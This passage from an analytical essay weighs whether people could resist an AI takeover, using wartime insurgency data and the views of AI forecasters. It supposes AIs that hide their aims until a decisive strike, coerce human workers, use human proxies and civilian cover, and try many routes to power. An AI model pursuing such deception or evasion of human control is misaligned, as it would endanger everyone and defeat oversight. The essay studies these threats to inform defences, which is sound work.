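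Even if AIs fought each other, they might treat their human allies as Spain treated Tlaxcala, which received privileges but not independence. People would gain lasting influence only if an AI still needed them after the war or had cared about them from the start.

### What the AI would need from people

An AI that took control today would need people's cooperation, as a human occupier does, because its chips and electricity depend on human work. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing after every human had died, including by mining materials and making chips. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years.

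Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how soon robots could do the physical work that people do. Lee thinks robots are a long way from matching the human hand's sense of touch and the body's ability to work for decades without major repairs. Cotra suspects robots mostly lack good enough software, which could improve quickly. Lee also raises the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI systems on this kind of work, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

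Until then, people could in principle refuse to work. However, if 30 million people are enough to keep the AI running, it needs only about one person in 280 worldwide, and it could pay or threaten them. But if only a few thousand engineers can run the most advanced chip factories, their refusal could do more damage than that of millions of others. Refusing would also hurt the strikers and their neighbours, who rely on the same power grid as the AI. As in occupied France, an AI might therefore get the labour it needed from people who hated it, though they would probably become less cooperative if the AI seemed likely to lose.

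Cotra thinks it matters a great deal how many workers an AI would need. If it needs tens of millions, it has to keep a large part of an economy going, but once the number falls to hundreds or thousands, a small group of people acting under threat or by choice would be enough. Lee doubts the number could fall that far without robots that can do everything, because even a mostly automated mine in Chile needs somebody there when a machine breaks.

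Most of the evidence about occupations would stop applying once an AI could do without human labour. MIRI compares people at that point to horses after cars replaced them. Economists sometimes argue that even a much more productive party gains from trading with a weaker one, but MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking what the weaker one has. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources. The closest historical precedents are campaigns of deportation and extermination, which the victims could rarely stop by themselves.

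### Hiding, restraint and allies

The identification problem would not protect people from an AI that had no use for them and was willing to kill everyone nearby.

An AI that still depended on people would have to tell loyal workers from saboteurs. Suppose that 1 percent of its 30 million workers are saboteurs, and that its monitoring catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list would then contain 270,000 saboteurs and 297,000 loyal workers, and punishing everyone on it would probably create more saboteurs. If it wrongly flagged only one loyal worker in 10,000, about 1 percent of the names would be wrong. A superintelligence would presumably analyse data better than any human intelligence service, but it couldn't extract information that the data didn't contain, and someone who told nobody about a plan might leave very little evidence. Grace similarly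 points out that no amount of intelligence may be enough to extend weather forecasts very far.

Guerrillas also need the enemy to show restraint because they leave their families within its reach. An AI might be restrained by values it learned in training. Grace finds it plausible that AIs trained on human data will learn something close to human values, much as image programs learned to draw convincing faces without being told what a face is. MIRI thinks training is far more likely to produce strange goals that only resemble the intended ones.

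Even if Grace is right about most AIs, restraint would be rarer among those that went to war with people, because AIs that care about people are less likely to fight them. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AIs care enough about people to show restraint, and that 1 of those 90 goes to war with people, compared with 5 of the other 10. Only one war in six would then be against a restrained opponent. An AI might also hold back because it feared retaliation, for example against its data centres, but only until it had protected them or no longer needed them.

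The explanation based on foreign support is the least encouraging for people, because humanity as a whole has no neighbour to arm it or shelter its leaders. If only part of the world had fallen under an AI's control, the rest could act as patron. Otherwise the only possible patron would be another AI, whose help might be decisive but could end as abruptly as the Shah's support for the Iraqi Kurds.

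### If the AI started out weak

An AI that turned against people today would start with far less material power than they have, as Cortés did in Mexico. Kokotajlo used the example of the conquistadors to argue that such an AI might need only a modest advantage in skill to win. It could use several things that have helped weak sides, though people could do something about each.

| What has helped weak sides | Why an AI might have it | What would work against it |
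|---|---|---|
| More at stake than the enemy | Losing could end its pursuit of its goal, while its owner might lose only a product | People who expected to die would have just as much at stake |
| Divisions among its enemies | Governments and companies compete and want the profits from AI | An obvious attack could unite them |
| Cover among civilians | Harmful and useful systems might run on the same machines | Owners can inspect and limit what runs on their machines |
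| An enemy that needs its cooperation | Firms, hospitals and armies may come to rely on AI | They can keep people and simpler systems able to take over |
| A foreign patron | A state might protect it in return for military or economic help | The patron could change its mind |

Karnofsky describes some AIs that act like a population waiting for a chance to revolt. They mostly behave well while people build more of them and give them more responsibility because it is profitable. He expects a few isolated incidents that don't lead the world to stop using AI. He thinks people would probably see warning signs but might not stop a takeover in time, because the AIs could start fighting very quickly once they saw a chance to succeed together, as people can in civil wars and revolutions.

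A rebel population already lives in the country, can own land and knows how to grow food. AIs would begin without most of these advantages. Grace points out that an intelligent person's achievements depend heavily on being employed, paid, listened to or elected. AIs may gain power slowly if they have no right to property and their earnings go to their owners. People could also give important jobs to humans with simpler tools because they can't verify what a more independent AI would do. Karnofsky answers that AIs could recruit human allies and have them hold property on the AIs' behalf. That is possible, but any of these allies could inform on the AIs.

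Delay might help either side. A patient AI, unlike the conquistadors, would have good reason to wait while people become more dependent on AI and AI becomes less dependent on people. But waiting would also give governments and developers time to improve their defences. Kraus criticises the book's story of an AI takeover for assuming that governments, companies and researchers would hardly react to increasingly capable AI. He expects visible disruptions before superintelligence arrives, and thinks researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

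Yudkowsky and Soares respond that methods tested on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that could. Kraus doubts there will be such a clear break between the two. If AIs improve gradually, some might try to seize power too early and fail, which would warn people, but if their abilities jump, the first serious attempt might succeed.

An AI that judged its chances well wouldn't attack early. MIRI expects a superintelligence to appear useful or stay hidden until it could strike decisively. Through the selection effect, disputes that people would have won would rarely become wars. If an AI attacked only when its actual chance of winning was at least 90 percent, people would win at most one war in ten, even if they would have won most of the wars it avoided. Human governments are poor at judging their chances, and whether an AI would be much better is disputed.

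### Strategy against a better strategist

If weak sides win by choosing the right strategy, a better strategist should benefit from that too. Arreguín-Toft's results allow a rough estimate of how much. Weak sides won 24 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of approach and 63 percent of the others. If the match between approaches caused this whole difference, the contest is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

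The weak sides in the published list won 29 percent of the wars with known strategies and outcomes. They would have won 43.5 percent if both sides had chosen their approaches at random. If the strong sides had always guessed their enemy's approach correctly, the weak sides' success rate would have fallen only 5 percentage points, to 24 percent. If the weak sides had always guessed correctly, it would have more than doubled, to 63 percent. On these figures, superior strategy would help an AI that starts out weak much more than one that already controls most of the world's resources.

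A player who flips a coin in matching pennies can't be outguessed, however clever the opponent. Armies can't randomize their strategy as well, because they take years to train for one kind of war and the enemy can see how they are fighting. Terrain and popular support explain some of the difference between 24 and 63 percent, so choosing the right strategy may matter less than that difference suggests.

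A superintelligence might also use approaches that are not on Arreguín-Toft's list. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory text from the volunteer project AISafety.info, includes "things we've never thought of at all" among the options. The two success rates don't show how a new approach would turn out, or the most that a side with more material power and new weapons could achieve.

MIRI notes that an AI could also pursue many routes to power at once and would need only one to work. Twenty independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would give it an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The IRA made a similar point in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton failed to kill the British prime minister, saying it had to be lucky only once. But if people would shut the AI down after noticing its first failure, its overall chance would be only 10 percent. The 88 percent figure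 holds only if the attempts happen together, or if nobody notices or understands the failures.

### Beyond the range of the evidence

Every war in the datasets was between groups of humans. Zweibelson (2023) argues in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* that our ideas about war may not apply to machines, because humans invented war, have fought it for human purposes and, until recently, made every decision in it. An army's will to fight, for example, may have no close equivalent in an AI.

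The historical record also contains no example of a gap like the one between people and a superintelligence. Some commanders were much better than others, but all of them had human brains and had grown up in human societies. Suppose that the largest gap in strategic skill in any past war was 1 unit, and that a disadvantage of 1 unit halves a weak side's odds of winning. This would reduce its chance from the 28.5 percent in Arreguín-Toft's data to about 17 percent.

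If a superintelligence has an advantage of 10 units, and each unit after the first halves the weak side's odds again, the weak side has about one chance in 2,600 of winning. If units after the first make no difference, it has about one chance in six (17 percent). The two assumptions differ only for gaps that have never occurred, so they fit every recorded war equally well, and more data on human wars would not help to choose between them.

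This weakens the argument that people could beat a superintelligence because the Vietnamese beat the United States. It also weakens the comparison with cavalry facing a modern army, and MIRI itself warns against relying too much on analogies. It applies less to Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors. Successful resistance to human strategists doesn't assure us that people could resist better ones, but if a modest advantage was sometimes enough for a small force to win, a larger advantage should usually be at least as good, other things being equal. Other things were not equal, however, since the conquistadors had bodies, could eat local food, and had descendants who could live in the country without anyone's permission.

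Relations between humans and animals do involve a large cognitive gap. AISafety.info argues that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the two species were equally numerous. Grace would presumably reply that most of this power comes from human society, since a lone person without tools is no match for a chimpanzee. Humans are also far more intelligent than rats and have tried for centuries to get rid of them, yet huge numbers still live in cities, partly because most cities don't think killing every rat is worth the cost. Conservationists thought it was worthwhile on the remote island of South Georgia, where they removed a rat population that had been there for more than 200 years. They declared the island free of rodents in 2018. People facing a superintelligence would be far better than rats at planning and working together, but they reproduce much more slowly and can't hide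 as easily.

Some premises don't depend on how a much greater intelligence would behave. Any AI needs chips and electricity, and researchers can already study who provides them. In their conversation, Cotra called for a detailed map of all the work that keeps AI systems running, from power plants to chip factories, with a count of the people it requires, repeated over time to see how fast that number shrinks.
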